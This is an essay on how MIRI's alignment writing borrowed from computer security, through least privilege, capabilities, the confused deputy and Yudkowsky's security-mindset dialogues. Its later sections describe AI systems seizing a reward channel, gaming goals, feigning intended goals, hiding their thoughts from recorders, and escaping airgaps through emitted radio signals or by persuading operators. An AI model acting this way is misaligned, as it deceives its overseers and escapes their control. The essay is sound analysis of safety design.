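# Security Mindset Without Security Architecture: What MIRI's Writing on AI Alignment Took from Computer Security

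## What is the difference between a security attitude and a security architecture?

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, called the Singularity Institute until 2013, was an early centre of this work. When MIRI's writers, especially Eliezer Yudkowsky, explained why they expected the problem to be hard, they often drew on computer security, a branch of engineering whose practitioners assume from the start that someone clever will try to break what they build. Security engineers have characteristic ways of both thinking and building systems, and it is possible to adopt the first without the second.

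### Thinking about failure

In *The Security Mindset*, a short essay for *Wired*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2008) described this way of thinking. He remembers opening an ant farm, a children's toy, with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card to fill in with the address where the company should post them. His friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was struck that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address written on the card.

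The friend understood how the scheme worked, but Schneier saw that it depends on buyers writing down their own address, which nothing makes them do. He says good security professionals look for such assumptions everywhere, and can't walk into a shop without noticing how they might steal from it. He contrasts engineering, which involves thinking about how to make a thing work, with the security mindset, which involves thinking about how somebody could make it fail.

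Readers objected in the essay's comments that any decent engineer thinks about failure. That is true, but another commenter, Pat Cahalan, pointed out that engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as too much sideways force on a building, flood-softened soil, or lightning on a power line. Security people study failures that someone deliberately causes, and an attacker, unlike a flood, can choose the weakest point.

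Schneier wants to teach people this habit of mind, though he thinks it far easier to teach them cryptography or safecracking. He praises an undergraduate course at the University of Washington whose students practised by writing security reviews of pill boxes, traffic lights and dormitory rooms. His essay, a magazine column, does not explain how someone who has learnt the habit should design a system. On LessWrong, a forum where much alignment discussion takes place, *Security Mindset* (abramdemski, 2022) quotes the ant-farm passage and adds, summarising two posts that Yudkowsky wrote in 2017, that spotting flaws is not enough to build a secure system.

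### Eight principles for building

Engineers had written down advice on building much earlier. In 1975 the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published a tutorial on what their abstract calls the "architectural structures", in hardware or software, that protection needs. A security architecture in this sense is the division of a system into parts, with rules for what each part may reach, so that one failure does limited damage. Their eight design principles still turn up in university lectures, Aarhus University's *Capabilities* (2023) among them:

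- *Economy of mechanism.* Keep the design simple enough that somebody can examine every path through it.
- *Fail-safe defaults.* Refuse access unless a rule expressly allows it, so that a mistake in the rules shows up as a complaint from a user who can't get in.
- *Complete mediation.* Check every access to every object, and distrust shortcuts that skip the check for the sake of speed.
- *Open design.* Keep the keys secret and let the design be public, because the design of a widely used system will not stay secret.
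- *Separation of privilege.* Where it is feasible, require two independent conditions for a sensitive action, so that one stolen key is not enough.
- *Least privilege.* Give every program and every user only the rights that the job needs.
- *Least common mechanism.* Share as little machinery as possible between users, since each shared part is another path along which information can leak.
- *Psychological acceptability.* Design the protection so that ordinary people will use it correctly.

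Some of these principles make flaws rarer or easier to find. Least privilege, separation of privilege and least common mechanism are based on the assumption that a flaw will get through anyway, and they limit the damage it can do.

Engineers adopted some of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles more than others. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, reports that least privilege and separation of privilege became standard practice, while simplicity and complete mediation did not become widely established. Smith illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit. Nobody can enter through it, and people inside may leave through it only in an emergency.

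Least privilege matters most for what follows. It was a staple principle, but systems did not always follow it. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro give the example of Solitaire, which needs only to draw in its window, receive clicks and keystrokes, and perhaps save a game to a file that the player picks. On the widely used operating systems of the time, it ran with all the player's rights. It could read the player's email and sell the contents to the highest bidder without breaking any of the system's rules. The operating system was working as specified, so the fault lay in the specification. An abstract from the same period, *Object capabilities for security* (2006), makes much the same point more mildly, that existing systems "often do a poor job" of least privilege. Phones have since improved somewhat by asking the owner before an app may read contacts or photographs, but many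 desktop programs still run with all the user's rights.

### Permission and authority

The word "privilege" can mean either permission or authority, which Mark Miller (2006) distinguishes in *Robust Composition*, a doctoral thesis on programs that have to cooperate without trusting one another. A permission is an access right that a program holds directly, while authority is everything the program can bring about, directly or through other programs that act on its requests.

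Miller and Shapiro explain the difference with two programs called Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read the password file and to send Bob messages. Bob has no permission to read the file, but Alice's code copies it into the messages. Bob therefore has authority to read the file, and neither program has broken a rule.

With no permission over the file, Bob satisfies least privilege if privilege means permission, but not if it means authority. Miller and Shapiro found it unclear which meaning Saltzer and Schroeder had intended, and they called the difference enormous. They chose authority, because harm comes from what a program can cause, by whatever route. Under the resulting Principle of Least Authority, each part gets only the total power to cause effects that its task requires.

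An investigator who counts only permissions can miss authority in the same way. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob revocable access to a resource called Carol. Alice can create a small program that forwards Bob's messages to Carol until Alice switches it off. This is careful practice, because Bob gets less than full and permanent access. But if a security officer learns that Carol has been tampered with and asks for a list of every program with permission to reach Carol, Bob will not be on it. Two researchers proposed such a list in 1984, and Miller and Shapiro use this case to show that a permissions-only audit can fail even when everyone behaves well.

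Authority is harder to calculate than permission. An analyst can read permissions from a graph of the system, with a point for each program or file and an arrow for each permission. To calculate authority, the analyst must also know how the programs along each path behave, or else assume that an effect can travel wherever the arrows lead. That assumption gives a safe upper limit, but often one too high to be useful. For example, the graph alone can't rule out that Alice's forwarder might give Bob a permanent connection to Carol. To rule that out and set a tighter limit, the analyst must read the forwarder's few lines of code, and the limit may be wrong if they misread them. Miller's definitions stayed informal for a decade, until *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016), by Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues including Miller, proposed formal versions based on a small model programming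 language.

All of this assumes that something enforces the arrows. Miller and Shapiro call it the base system, and give as examples the kernel, which is the core of an operating system, and the "TCB", or trusted computing base, which is the set of parts that must work correctly for a system to be secure. "Trusted" means only that everything else depends on those parts, so a flaw in them can undo every rule above. That is why the designers of 1970s security kernels tried to make this base small enough to check.

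### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy describes the best-known case of authority exceeding permission in *The Confused Deputy*, a story he calls "nearly true". It is set at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, was stored in a system directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.

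Later the staff made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held BILL, the file containing the company's billing information.

A customer learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had a license to write in SYSX and opened the file. The company lost its billing information because the debugging output overwrote it.

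The customer never had permission to write to BILL. In Miller's terms, which the Aarhus University slides use, the customer still had the authority to do so through the compiler. Hardy calls the compiler a deputy because it acts on behalf of others, and a confused one because its power came from two sources. The customer lent it the right to write to the customer's own files, and Tymshare lent it the license. A request to open a file did not specify which of these it relied on.

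UT Austin's *Confused Deputy*, another set of lecture slides, attributes the problem to too much ambient authority. A program with ambient authority only has to name a resource, and the system grants the request if any of the program's rights covers it.

Hardy explains the problems with the obvious repairs. Stopping the compiler from writing outside the customer's directory would block customers who had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Making it refuse any file in SYSX would block people with a legitimate claim to put output there, and the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote that code. Making it refuse BILL by name would leave other sensitive files in SYSX unprotected, and somebody would have to amend the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when the programmers finished it, and became wrong when somebody else added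 the license for an unrelated reason.

Each of these repairs is a patch, a fix that closes one known hole and leaves the design as it was. Tymshare's rules for opening a file had grown the same way. Every clause that allowed a new class of access opened holes in previously secure programs, and every restriction broke working programs. When Hardy last wrote the rule out, it took fourteen "and"s and "or"s. The company then added a command that let programs state whose authority they were using. This helped, but some programs turned out to need more than two kinds of authority, and there were other kinds of authority besides access to files.

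### The same compiler with capabilities

Hardy's own solution was to have a program request a file by presenting a capability, which both identifies the file and carries the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to use the object it names. This sense of the word is unrelated to how able an AI system is. The idea was already familiar in 1975. Miller and Shapiro trace it to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn.

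On those terms, the staff who install the compiler give it a capability to write to STAT and nothing else in SYSX. A customer who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the output file, which the customer must already hold. The compiler uses the staff's capability to write its statistics and the customer's capability to write the debugging output, so it never uses the staff's authority on a file the customer chose. A customer who wants to overwrite the billing file may still know its name, but the compiler doesn't open files by name. The system doesn't need a check to block the attack, because the customer has no way to make the request.

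Suppose instead that the compiler is faulty, or somebody has tampered with it. It can damage the statistics and whatever this customer passed to it, but it can't reach the billing information. Under the old arrangement, it could have damaged every file in SYSX and every file the customer had the right to change.

Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy one file to another. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the copying program receives two names and has to find the files itself, so it must be able to open anything the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command interpreter opens both files and passes `cat` the two open connections, which are all it needs. (Unix still runs `cat` with the user's full rights.) The least authority that will do the job is therefore, for `cp`, everything the user has and, for `cat`, access to two files. Limiting a program's authority depends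 on how the designer has arranged for programs to receive access to what they need, as well as on how strictly a finished program is restricted.

Most operating systems instead keep an access control list with each file, showing which users may open it. Textbooks often present lists and capabilities as the same table of users and files, read by columns or by rows. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) reply in *Capability Myths Demolished* that a fixed table leaves out how rights change and how programs refer to things. On a list-based system, a program refers to a file by a name that is separate from the right to use it, and this separation made the compiler's mistake possible. The lists are also coarse because in practice they name user accounts. Solitaire and a banking program run by the same person therefore have the same rights, whereas a capability system can give each running program its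 own.

Capabilities also make it easier to work out how far power can spread. A program can get a capability in only four ways: it holds the capability when the system starts, it creates the object the capability refers to, its creator gives it the capability when creating it, or another program that already holds the capability sends it. If no path connects two groups of programs, none can form between them later. This holds only if the trusted computing base prevents forgery. A language such as C++ does not prevent it, because it lets a program turn an ordinary number into a reference. Miller and Shapiro also set aside covert channels, in which programs pass information through routes the rules do not govern, such as the timing of their actions.

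The people who make this case had capability systems of their own. Hardy reported that such systems were smaller than their rivals and performed excellently, but he worked for the company behind one of them, KeyKOS. Readers can, however, follow each step of the compiler argument without taking anyone's word for it. Later systems also used capabilities. The Aarhus slides list seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness, and CheriBSD, which relies on special hardware.

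In *New paper*, which announces an essay with Bill Tulloh and Jonathan Shapiro, Miller (2004) observes that programmers hand out excess authority to make things work, while their own principles demand least authority to keep things safe. He adds that treating security as a separate concern has not closed the gap, which bears on when security work has to happen. At Tymshare, for example, programs already expected to open files by name by the time the company added its command for choosing between authorities.

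A security attitude helps a designer anticipate what could go wrong, while a security architecture determines how much the system loses when something does. Suppose somebody with Schneier's habit of mind had been at Tymshare the day the staff added the license, and had asked what would happen if a customer named one of the company's own files. The question would have exposed the hole, and the staff would have put in a check for BILL, but the next sensitive file would be safe only if somebody asked again. With capabilities, the billing information would survive even an attack through the compiler that nobody foresaw, provided the trusted base works correctly. That design takes the attitude too, because somebody has to think hard about which capabilities to hand out and whether the base deserves its trust.

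## What did MIRI's writers take from computer security?

MIRI's writers first took an attitude from computer security. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, quoted Schneier's essay in the MIRI blog post *AI Risk and the Security Mindset*. He complained that people who wrote about safe or ethical AI often seemed to ask how a proposed solution would work instead of how it would fail.

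His example is a proposal for a harmless adviser, an AI that would be very good at prediction and would only answer questions in text, choosing answers that it predicted would achieve the questioner's goal. Viliam Bur thought of a way this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI answers that the patient will soon die whatever anyone does, and that this forecast is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that the patient will respond with suicide, which gets rid of the disease for certain and at no cost.

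The AI in this story follows the text-only rule and picks the answer that scores best, but the question didn't specify that the patient wanted to live. The harm requires no attacker and no ill will toward the patient. In Miller's terms, the AI has permission only to print words, but through the patient it has authority to cause a death.

Muehlhauser added that this habit of mind was one of the traits MIRI looked for in potential hires. It wanted researchers who would ask why a piece of mathematics might not quite capture what people care about, and try to break a result before relying on it. He also warned against endless scepticism, since researchers still have to think in probabilities.

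### Presuming that the next idea fails

*AI safety mindset*, a page that Yudkowsky and others wrote for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, compares the two fields more fully. They begin by saying that security engineers face an enemy from the start, whereas an AI will not be an enemy if its designers succeed. The designers still have to look for problems in much the same way, by asking whether the AI has some clever and unexpected way to get more of what it pursues.

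Their central example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an agent that picks whatever actions will bring it the most reward. No real computer could run it. The reward is a number that arrives through a special channel, which Hutter imagined people would control and use to train the agent. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing the channel. This behavior would follow from Hutter's definition rather than from a malfunction.

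Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher, thought that an AI with the goal of compressing its sensory data better and better would take up science and art. The page argues that those might help somewhat, but that the AI would do far better to build devices that emit encrypted streams of zeros and then reveal the key, because data that had looked random would then compress to almost nothing. It suggests that Schmidhuber's mind was reluctant to search for this answer. Cryptographers know this problem well. Philip Zimmermann, who invented the encryption program PGP, devised a cipher at college that he thought would defeat any intelligence agency, and years later found it in textbooks as a simple homework exercise.

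Arbital's writers borrow from logic to explain why security is harder than building bridges. A bridge engineer needs one design that stands up:

∃ design: the design stands.

A cryptographer needs one design that survives every attack within the enemy's reach:

∃ design ∀ attack: the attack fails.

A cipher is secure only if every possible attack on it fails, and a thousand failed attacks do not prove that the next one will fail. This makes it hard for a cryptographer to build a secure cipher and to know that it is secure. Likewise, a claim that a certain goal will lead an AI to behave in a certain way is true only if nothing else the AI could do would score higher on that goal. MIRI's writers therefore want researchers to presume that every idea, including their own, is flawed until it has survived a sustained attack.

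They also prefer simple designs, as Saltzer and Schroeder did. The designers of Enigma, the German cipher machine, made the cipher more complicated by adding a part that sent each letter back through the wheels, but this meant that no letter could stand for itself, which greatly helped the codebreakers. MIRI had a related initiation exercise in which a new researcher wrote a short program meant to either do something useful or destroy the world if run on an imaginary computer of unlimited power. Senior colleagues then argued about what the program would actually do.

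In one story on the page, a builder's program performs a dangerous action only when it receives a 20-character password. The builder proves mathematically that the program can reply only "Yep" or "Nope", puts the machine in a fortress behind a door with 12 locks, and rigs it to explode if anyone comes through the wall. A cryptographer says the password will probably be easy to extract. The program checks a guess one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with the right first character takes very slightly longer to fail. An attacker can use the delay to find the first character, then the second, and so on.

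If there are 95 characters to choose from, an attacker guessing blindly faces about 4 × 10^39 possible passwords. The timing attack needs at most 1,900 different guesses, though the attacker must repeat each one many times to average out random delays. The builder's proof was sound, but it covered only the content of the replies. The cryptographer compares the fortress to a gate a hundred metres high in the middle of a desert, which an intruder can walk around. Arbital's writers doubt that people could ever reliably outwit a superhuman AI, so they want the first line of defence to be an AI that does not want to do harm.

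### Optimization without an enemy

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* is the first of two fictional dialogues that Yudkowsky published in November 2017. Amber, a philanthropist, asks why security should be a separate subject when programmers already try to stop computers from misbehaving. Coral, a computer security professional who mostly speaks for Yudkowsky, answers with an arithmetic argument.

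Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, or 8,000 bits, so that there are 2^8000 possible inputs, or about 10^2400. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, that is one input in 10^2300. A computer that had tried a billion random inputs a second since the universe began would have tested about 4 × 10^26 of them, and the chance that even one was bad would be less than one in 10^2273. Random testing would almost certainly miss the fault, but somebody who understands the program may be able to work out which inputs trigger it.

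Amber concludes that the difficulty is having to outwit a clever adversary. Coral says this is almost right, but that the difficulty comes from optimization, meaning any systematic force that selects for particular outcomes. If a program has no way to misbehave, even the most brilliant attacker can't make it misbehave. A program that misbehaves only in a few rare cases may be safe against accidents but unsafe against anything that searches for those cases.

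This correction extends the analogy to AI. A system that searches a vast number of plans for the highest-scoring one does not pick plans at random. If a rare plan scores well because the score fails to capture what the designers wanted, a powerful search will tend to find it, as Bur's adviser did, even if nobody intends harm. The arithmetic alone does not show this, however. A search finds bad inputs more often than chance only if what it selects for is correlated with them. An attacker selects for misbehaviour on purpose, but the claim that an AI's search would also favour it needs a separate argument.

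A commenter on the Arbital page pressed this point by distinguishing two dangers. The first is that designers optimize a system for some goal and regret it when the system pursues that goal to the limit, as with AIXI. The commenter found it sensible to guard against this. The second is that designers optimize for one goal and get a system that pursues another, and the commenter thought the page had merely asserted that this danger resembles the security problem. Yudkowsky replied that such a system might pretend to pursue the intended goal, which would make it much like an intelligent adversary. He also thought that training produces a mismatch of goals by default, citing evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who mostly care about other things. If he is right about that, the comparison with security fits well, but one example from biology does not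 settle how often training produces such a mismatch.

### The password ladder

Yudkowsky divides the security mindset in two. The easier half, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking each one. The harder half is defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions. Amber suggests the name "deep security" for it, and Coral accepts without much enthusiasm. The division is Yudkowsky's own, though he thinks security professionals already practise both halves.

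He illustrates it with a computer that has to check users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that somebody might read the password file, and hides it in a specially protected part of the disk. This works only if nobody can read that part. The code that protects it is rarely used, so it may have more bugs than the rest of the code, and there may be a way to reach the disk that bypasses it.

Amber proposes encrypting the file. But the computer has to decrypt it to check a password, so it must keep the key somewhere, and an attacker can try to steal it. Amber then suggests hiding the key in a second special place. Coral asks why she doesn't use seven keys in seven places, and Amber admits that this sounds silly but can't say why.

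In Coral's own solution, the computer stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file can't log in with the hashes in it. The computer should still keep people from reading the disk, in case the hash turns out to be weak. It should also add a salt, a few random characters that it combines with each password before hashing. Without salt, a thief could look up stolen hashes in a ready-made table of hashes of common passwords. In Arbital's example, a table may well contain the hash of "rainbow", but it won't contain the hash of "Q4bLrainbow".

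Some invented numbers show why seven keys are silly. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding any one key by searching its hiding place. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all seven is 0.1^7, or one in ten million. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that the attacker can read the whole disk and so get every key at once. The chance of finding all *n* keys becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1^*n*, which never falls below 1%. Finally, suppose the code for each extra hiding place might contain the fatal bug, which adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance that the attacker can read the disk.

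| Keys | Independent searches | With a shared 1% flaw | With a shared flaw that grows with each key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% | 2.29% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.10% | 1.70% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 1.00% | 2.80% |

With a shared flaw, seven keys are about 100,000 times weaker than they would be if the keys were independent. An attacker who has six keys almost certainly got them by reading the disk, and so almost certainly has the seventh too. In the last column, three keys are the best choice, and seven are worse than two.

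Coral thinks fallback defences can be wise as long as they don't make the system harder to understand or give attackers more to aim at. But she prioritises one main defence that ought simply to work over any series of weaker ones that might. An intern at the National Security Agency needs only an afternoon to break twenty home-made codes applied in a row, even if the amateur who applied them feels safe in assuming that at least one is unbreakable.

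The numbers also show that several defences do help when they fail for different reasons. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, gives the example of splitting a key into shares kept by different people, so that an attacker has to compromise most or all of them. The commenter counts this as deep security too. Coral's argument doesn't rule this out, since she was objecting to seven keys on one disk.

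### The safety-story

Coral says a system's security rests on a story about why the system is safe, and she wants that story to use as few assumptions as possible. Hashing passwords removes the assumption that an attacker can't trick the computer into decrypting them. The assumptions also have to be true, so a story with two true assumptions is better than a story with one false one.

She suggests an exercise, though she doubts it will work. The designer writes the story down as neutral facts, without words such as "fail" or "enough" that bring in the designer's hopes. For example, the designer would replace "nobody can guess the password" with "every password has at least 50 bits of entropy" and "no attacker can make more than a trillion tries". Entropy measures how unpredictable something is, and 50 bits corresponds to 2^50, or about 10^15, equally likely passwords. A trillion tries would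 then find the right one about once in 1,100 cases.

Amber objects that "can" is another hopeful word, so Coral breaks the second statement down further into three: the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attacker gives up within a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Multiplied together, these limits allow roughly 800 billion tries, which is under a trillion.

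But the calculation in the new version again assumes that the password file stays secret. Coral recommended hashing so that security would not depend on that assumption. A limit of one try per second slows only attackers who go through the login page. A thief with a copy of the hashed passwords can test guesses as fast as their hardware allows.

A former security consultant, commenting under the LessWrong copy of *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, says 30 bits of entropy are often enough against guesses through the login page. If somebody has stolen the database, the commenter considers passwords under 45 bits lost and says anyone with less than 80 should feel uncomfortable. Coral's 50 bits are near the bottom of that 45-to-80-bit range.

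The consultant shares much of Yudkowsky's outlook. For the consultant, the security mindset means focusing on failure modes and trade-offs, and the specific attacks in the comment are accurate, but after-the-fact, justifications of an intuition. That fits Coral's claim that the skill is hard to put into words. The consultant also agrees that a server should not trust itself to store passwords, and adds that it should not trust itself to hold them in memory either.

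The consultant disagrees with the dialogue here and calls the standard login "horrible" even with salt and a good hash, because the user still sends the real password to the server every time. A fake website can collect it, and so can malicious code on the real one. In the consultant's preferred design, the browser uses the password to compute a secret key, and the server stores only a matching public key. Once the server has proved its identity, the browser proves that it holds the secret key without sending it. According to the consultant, cryptographers have solved the problem but hardly anyone uses the solution, partly because browser makers and websites would have to agree on it.

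So Coral's example of a deep solution still contains an assumption that a better design removes. She partly concedes this when she mentions that somebody might read a password from the computer's memory after the user has typed it. The comment supports her general advice, but it also shows that a designer can remove one bad assumption and think the work is done while still relying on another.

Another commenter on the same page, who had recently taken a university course in computer security, disagreed with Yudkowsky's suggestion that the deeper skill is partly a rare talent. The commenter noted that the exam marks had a single peak, whereas a talent that people either have or lack might have produced two. Marks from one class are weak evidence, but Yudkowsky offers little more for his view. The commenter also recognised several textbook principles in the dialogue, including least privilege,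 and guessed that the lecture notes contained more insight.

### Robustness as an afterthought

In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber has invested in a company that raised $100 million to build drones that fly around poor countries buying and selling goods. Its head, Mr Topaz, plans to start thinking about security once the company has a prototype and a small pilot market. Amber asks whether Coral could give him a few tips then.

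Coral replies that nobody can add robustness to software after building it. Amber imagines adding a password prompt to every internet-facing service, which might take a couple of days. But an attacker can also exploit whatever lies behind those services. Coral says that every part an attacker can reach must be robust, as must every part those parts interact with, and so on through the system. (Commenters disputed this, citing Qubes, an operating system that isolates programs from one another.) The builders must also give up features. OpenBSD, an operating system that prioritizes security, can't do a tenth of what the popular Ubuntu does, because its developers could not review that much code. Coral expects a secure version of a novel project to take at least two years or 50% longer, whichever is less, and calls this estimate very optimistic.

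Coral also does not think an outside adviser could rescue the company. The adviser would have to win an argument every time security required giving something up, so she wants somebody with the full security mindset among the founders. She explains her pessimism with odds. If the odds against Topaz are 1,000,000 to 1 and good advice improves them fivefold, they become 200,000 to 1, and his probability of success rises from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would take a project from a 15% chance to about 47%. Advice therefore helps most when a project already has the fundamentals right. Coral made up the million-to-one figure, and one commenter doubted that somebody with a real security mindset would state such a confident estimate.

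The same commenter offered PayPal as a counterexample. The company did not foresee having to deal with fraud, and it became successful largely because it learned to fight it. Another commenter described a maker of medical equipment that got reasonably good at security after promoting a developer to security chief and sending him to training courses and hacker conferences. After some years he could judge consultants' work and hire real experts. Both cases count against Coral's claim that a company which starts without the skill is doomed. But these companies survived their early mistakes and had time to learn. Coral's argument is strongest where a first failure would be too severe to recover from.

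She makes that distinction herself. She thinks it is probably better to fix bugs as they show up when software handles no money or valuable data, can't injure anyone, has few users and isn't connected to the internet. Amber says no when asked whether the drones carry only a little of the company's cash each day, whether the company could repay every customer after a total loss, and whether anyone checks paper receipts daily.

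Yudkowsky usually calls a patch a "shallow" defence, and Coral says that shallow defences are often good ideas. He objects only to resting the case for a system's safety on them. A hole shows that the designers believed something false about the system. Closing it stops one attack, but the false belief may have other consequences that nobody has found yet.

Both the first dialogue and the Arbital page illustrate this with companies that sent email from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Somebody registered the domain and began receiving the replies, including bounced messages that contained bank statements and details of military bases in Iraq. An ordinary paranoid would have asked how likely it was that anyone would register the domain. Coral would rather send the email so that it does not matter where the replies go. OpenBSD's developers similarly treat any bug that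 can crash the system as a critical security hole, even if nobody has shown how an attacker could use it, because a crash proves that the code does not work as they thought.

Arbital's writers extend this to cases without any attacker. If a space probe's software would crash when seven planets line up, NASA's engineers should fix it rather than reason that the planets never will, because the software is not supposed to crash. Similarly, Yudkowsky told his critic under that page that designers who have closed every gap they noticed between the AI's goal and their own do not yet know what gaps remain. They still have to write down why they think the remaining gaps are small enough, and let other people attack the reasoning.

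Another commenter on the page complained that MIRI had not shown this caution to be worth its drawbacks at such an early stage. Many proposals for controlling AI seemed likely to fail for more mundane reasons, such as making a system a hundred times as expensive to run. The commenter wanted to find some approaches that might work in practice and then judge them by the standards of security, and guessed that this would also have been the right order in the early days of cryptography. Coral's warning about afterthoughts is a reason not to wait until a product exists, but the commenter was talking about research ideas, which are much easier to discard.

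Yudkowsky still argues from engineering projects that have to work the first time. He does so in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, which Kraus (2025) reviewed in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Adler's review, which has the same title as the book, reports its claim that keeping a superintelligence under control would be like the most difficult of space missions, but harder. Adler explains that engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars until the craft enters the planet's atmosphere, and by then they can't bring it back for repairs. The comparison repeats Arbital's space probe example and its requirement that the design be right in advance. Writers on LessWrong were still linking to the 2017 dialogue in July 2026.

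## Why did they put the AI's goals before limits on its access?

The idea that an AI's goals matter more than the barriers around it is older than MIRI's arguments from ciphers and passwords. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a design study for the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky (2001) told programmers to stop treating the AI as an opponent. This was seven years before Schneier's essay on the security mindset and twelve years before Muehlhauser quoted that essay for MIRI. At the time, Yudkowsky based his advice on how fast an AI might improve and how badly people misjudge minds unlike their own.

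### Safeguards with the AI's consent

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose real-world plans and actions help people and don't harm them. He wanted its designers to be conservative in the engineer's sense. A conservative forecaster of a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, but a conservative engineer designing the bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky told designers to assume that nobody could pull the plug if the first AI went wrong, even though a cautious forecaster might assume someone could. He told them to allow for an AI that might become superintelligent within weeks or hours, have its own nanotechnology, and hide its harmful thoughts from anyone who looked. He also called it conservative to assume that people can't constrain an AI by force.

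He thought this rapid rise was the most likely outcome, but he also argued from the stakes. An AI that runs a city's traffic has charge of a few million lives, while a superintelligence could affect billions. On a strict calculation, a 0.1% chance of superintelligence would matter as much as the certainty of the traffic controller. (There were about six billion people in 2001, and 0.1% of six billion is six million.)

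Yudkowsky argued that people plan badly for AI because evolution gave them instincts for dealing with rivals. They imagine the AI as a djinn that resents its orders and twists the wording of a wish, so they worry about loopholes and add safeguard after safeguard. He called this the "adversarial attitude". He thought the safeguards would matter only long after the AI had started to go wrong, when the designers would already have lost. Somebody who decides to cross the street doesn't worry about misreading the decision as an order to pave over the street, because the same mind makes the decision and carries it out. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would itself form the wishes of an idealized, altruistic person, so that it would have no order to misread.

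He still wanted safeguards, but he thought they needed the AI's consent, because he expected the AI to rewrite its own code. Suppose a programmer writes a craving for ice cream into the source code. An AI that reviews its own code would treat that line only as evidence that a programmer once thought it should crave ice cream. If typing the same suggestion at the console wouldn't persuade the AI, the line of code won't work either.

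This reasoning applies to safeguards inside the AI's own program. An operating system can block a program from opening a file without the program's consent, as long as the program can't alter the operating system. Yudkowsky would not have accepted that this condition holds for the AI, since he expected it to have nearly absolute physical power. His case for consent therefore depends heavily on how powerful the AI is.

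He also thought a Friendly AI would readily consent to precautions. If asked to assess another AI of roughly the same design, it would notice that the other was new and untested and recommend precautions. It should reach the same verdict about itself, as long as it has no selfish bias. One precaution he suggested was a "poor man's flight recorder", which copies the AI's thoughts in human-readable form to storage that the AI can't tamper with. The recorder would then capture an intention to hide something before the AI could act on it.

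The AI would accept having its thoughts recorded because it can work out that, if a later version of itself comes to believe it should hide its thoughts, that version has more likely gone wrong than found a good reason. Yudkowsky wanted safeguards that the later version could not defeat, which is hard to reconcile with his assumption that nobody can constrain an AI by force. Having the present AI help design the safeguards helps a little, but a successor that improves in hours would soon be smarter than the AI that designed its restraints.

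### A rule against running the search

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* turns the attitude of 2001 into a design rule for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think about any subject as people do. The AGI should be designed so that it never comes into conflict with its operators. If it has an off-switch, the designers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, rather than how to post armed guards around it. If the AI isn't ready to act on the Internet, they should first ask how to build one that would do nothing there even if it had access.

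One reason for the rule is that designers are responsible for what their AI computes. Everything the computer does, including running code that the AI later writes for itself, follows from code that people chose to run. Designers who run a computation that looks for ways to hurt them have made a mistake even before it finds any. Arbital compares them to someone who builds a toaster with one part to heat the bread and a tiny refrigerator to cool it down again.

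They also put goals first because they think of an AI as a search through possible plans. An AI told to put one strawberry on a plate looks for a plan that ends with one strawberry on the plate. If some plans would go better with Internet access, the search may also turn up ways to get it. Designers who respond with an airgap, which means leaving the computer unconnected to any network, hope the search won't find any. But the AI might vary its memory accesses so that the hardware gives off mobile-phone signals, or talk its operators into letting it out. The writers add that neither route would really be unexpected, because any route a person can write down is one someone has already thought of.

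They say it would probably be wise to keep an AI under development off the Internet, however safe its design looks, and they compare this airgap to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts down, but no plan calls for a meltdown that the shell then contains. Likewise, if the AI ever tries to escape, its designers should be astonished and should find out which of their assumptions was false.

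In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, Yudkowsky (2017) applies the rule to every safeguard. A designer who wants to keep the AI in a box should start by asking how to build an agent that cares only about things inside the box, rather than by adding twelve layers of Faraday cage (metal screening that blocks radio signals) and fifteen metres of concrete.

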